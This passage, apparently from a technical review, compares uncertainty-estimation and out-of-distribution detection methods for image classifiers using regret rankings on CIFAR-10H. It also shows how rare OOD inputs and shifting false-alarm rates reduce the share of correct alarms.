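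Paplhám and colleagues therefore test directly whether an uncertainty score identifies images with high regret. They accept images in order of increasing score, compute the mean regret of the accepted images at each stage, and average these means to get an area $A$. They then normalise it:

$$\frac{A - A_{\text{ideal}}}{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{ideal}}}$$

Suppose two images have regrets of 0 and 0.6. If the score ranks the image with zero regret first, the mean regret is 0 after accepting one image and 0.3 after accepting both, so $A$ is 0.15. A random order gives an $A$ of 0.30 on average, and the reverse order gives 0.45. These three values normalise to 0, 1 and 2, where lower is better.

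The test needs the true label probabilities, estimated here from repeated human labels. One dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. The others are eight smaller image collections, with subjects such as plankton and trees, and a set of faces whose ages people had guessed.

The CIFAR-10H comparison covers fourteen methods using ResNet-18 networks, with CIFAR-100 images as the OOD data. The table shows seven of the methods, with ranks in brackets. An evidential network predicts a distribution over class probabilities in one pass, and SWAG averages predictions from several sets of weights sampled around the end of one training run.

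| Method | AUROC, OOD | Regret, normalised | Regret, not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | 90.2% (1) | 0.478 (8) | 0.136 (3) |
| DDU | 89.9% (2) | 0.438 (5) | 0.156 (4) |
| BatchEnsemble | 87.5% (3) | 0.457 (6) | 0.163 (5) |
| Evidential network | 86.1% (5) | 0.153 (1) | 0.814 (14) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.4% (8) | 0.540 (10) | 0.197 (9) |
| SWAG | 82.2% (11) | 0.246 (2) | 0.112 (1) |
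| SNGP | 81.6% (12) | 0.370 (3) | 0.122 (2) |

The fourteen methods' rankings at detection and at ordering images by regret were only weakly correlated (rank correlation 0.18). The deep ensemble ranked first at detection but eighth on regret, while SNGP ranked twelfth at detection and third on regret. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the weak correlation, because regret rankings from different seeds had a correlation of 0.93.

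However, the regret ranking depends on the scoring rule and on normalisation. With the Brier score instead of the log loss, the ensemble came fourth and SNGP eleventh. Normalisation removes differences in how good the predictions are. Without it, the evidential network fell from first place to last and the ensemble rose to third. The ranking without normalisation matters to a user who will act on the accepted predictions.

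Rankings on the two tasks were more strongly correlated on the face images (0.64 for near-OOD detection) than on the smaller collections with stable regret rankings (median 0.21). None of these experiments tested an ImageNet classifier, so the corresponding ranking on ImageNet is unknown. The regret test also can't replace OOD detection, because a novel-class image has no correct label among the training classes.

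A high correlation between estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be accurate, because the true values may also be correlated. On CIFAR-10H, the true values calculated from repeated labels had a rank correlation of 0.87. Mucsányi and colleagues had treated high correlations between the estimates as a sign that methods fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* also recommends matching the measure to the task. A measure used to decide which images to leave unlabelled, for instance, should use the same loss as the evaluation.

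Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue more broadly that classifiers are the wrong basis for OOD detectors, partly because of feature collapse. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7% because dog and cat features overlapped.

Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution (OOD) images using the features of four ImageNet networks. Even with OOD examples to learn from, these classifiers made many errors on the harder test sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method, but a nonlinear classifier might do better. They also argue that ensembling does not solve the underlying problem. This is consistent with the gains from ensembles on ImageNet,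 since a detector can improve without using the ideal score.

### How rare OOD images change the result

AUROC and FPR@95 do not depend on how common OOD images are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Let $\pi$ be the share of OOD images among all inputs, $d$ the share of OOD images that the detector flags, and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The share of flagged images that are truly OOD is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

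Xia and Bouganis's results with five ResNet-50s provide realistic values. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the energy score detected an average of 52.3% of OOD images with one network and 56.6% with five. The table shows the share of alarms that would be correct.

| OOD images among inputs | One network | Ensemble of five | Detector that catches every OOD image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.3% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
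| 10% | 53.7% | 55.7% | 69.0% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 10.3% | 16.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

When 1% of images are OOD, about nine in ten alarms from either the single network or the ensemble are false. Even if a detector caught every OOD image, more than 80% of its alarms would still be false, so a user in this setting needs a lower false-alarm rate.

Whether an ensemble is worth the extra computation also depends on what share of the images are OOD. Among 100,000 images of which 1,000 are OOD, the ensemble would catch about 43 more OOD images than the single network. It would need 400,000 additional network runs, or more than 9,000 for each extra OOD image caught. If 10% of the images were OOD, it would need about 900 additional runs for each extra one caught.

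A detector with a higher AUROC can still have a smaller share of correct alarms. Suppose detector A catches 10% of OOD images at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 95% at a rate of 20%, while detector B catches 60% and 70% at the same two rates. If their ROC curves are straight lines between these points, A has an AUROC of 0.88 and B has 0.81. But if 1% of images are OOD and the user can tolerate a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, 38% of B's alarms are correct, compared with 9% of A's.

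*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports a similar case for detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 56.5% of one detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 12.8% for an ensemble with 9.4 times the false-alarm rate.

Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other, and *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) recommends AUPR when OOD images are rare. But an AUPR measured on equal numbers of ID and OOD images is a poor guide to performance in a system where 1% of images are OOD.

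The false-alarm rate may also change after deployment. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that a single threshold produces different false-alarm rates for different classes, so the overall rate changes when some classes become more common. In the example with 100,000 images, a one-percentage-point increase in that rate would add 990 false alarms, almost as many as there are OOD images.

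Delay also matters when inputs arrive in a stream. In *reinforcement learning*, where a system learns by acting in an environment, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) found that detectors could separate normal from abnormal situations well but still be slow to cross their alarm threshold.

Most wrong labels may be on images from classes the model was trained on. Given 99,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images, the standard ResNet-50, with 76.2% accuracy, would mislabel about 23,600 of the ID images. A perfect novel-class detector would remove only the OOD images and accept all the mislabeled ID ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) found that even a perfect OOD detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests, and that it could also reject many correct predictions on shifted images.

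A user who needs reliable labels should therefore measure both kinds of mistake together. Xia did this by weighting accepted OOD images and accepted misclassified ID images equally, again with equal numbers of ID and OOD images. On this measure, cascades of two networks outperformed larger single networks at every level of computation tested.
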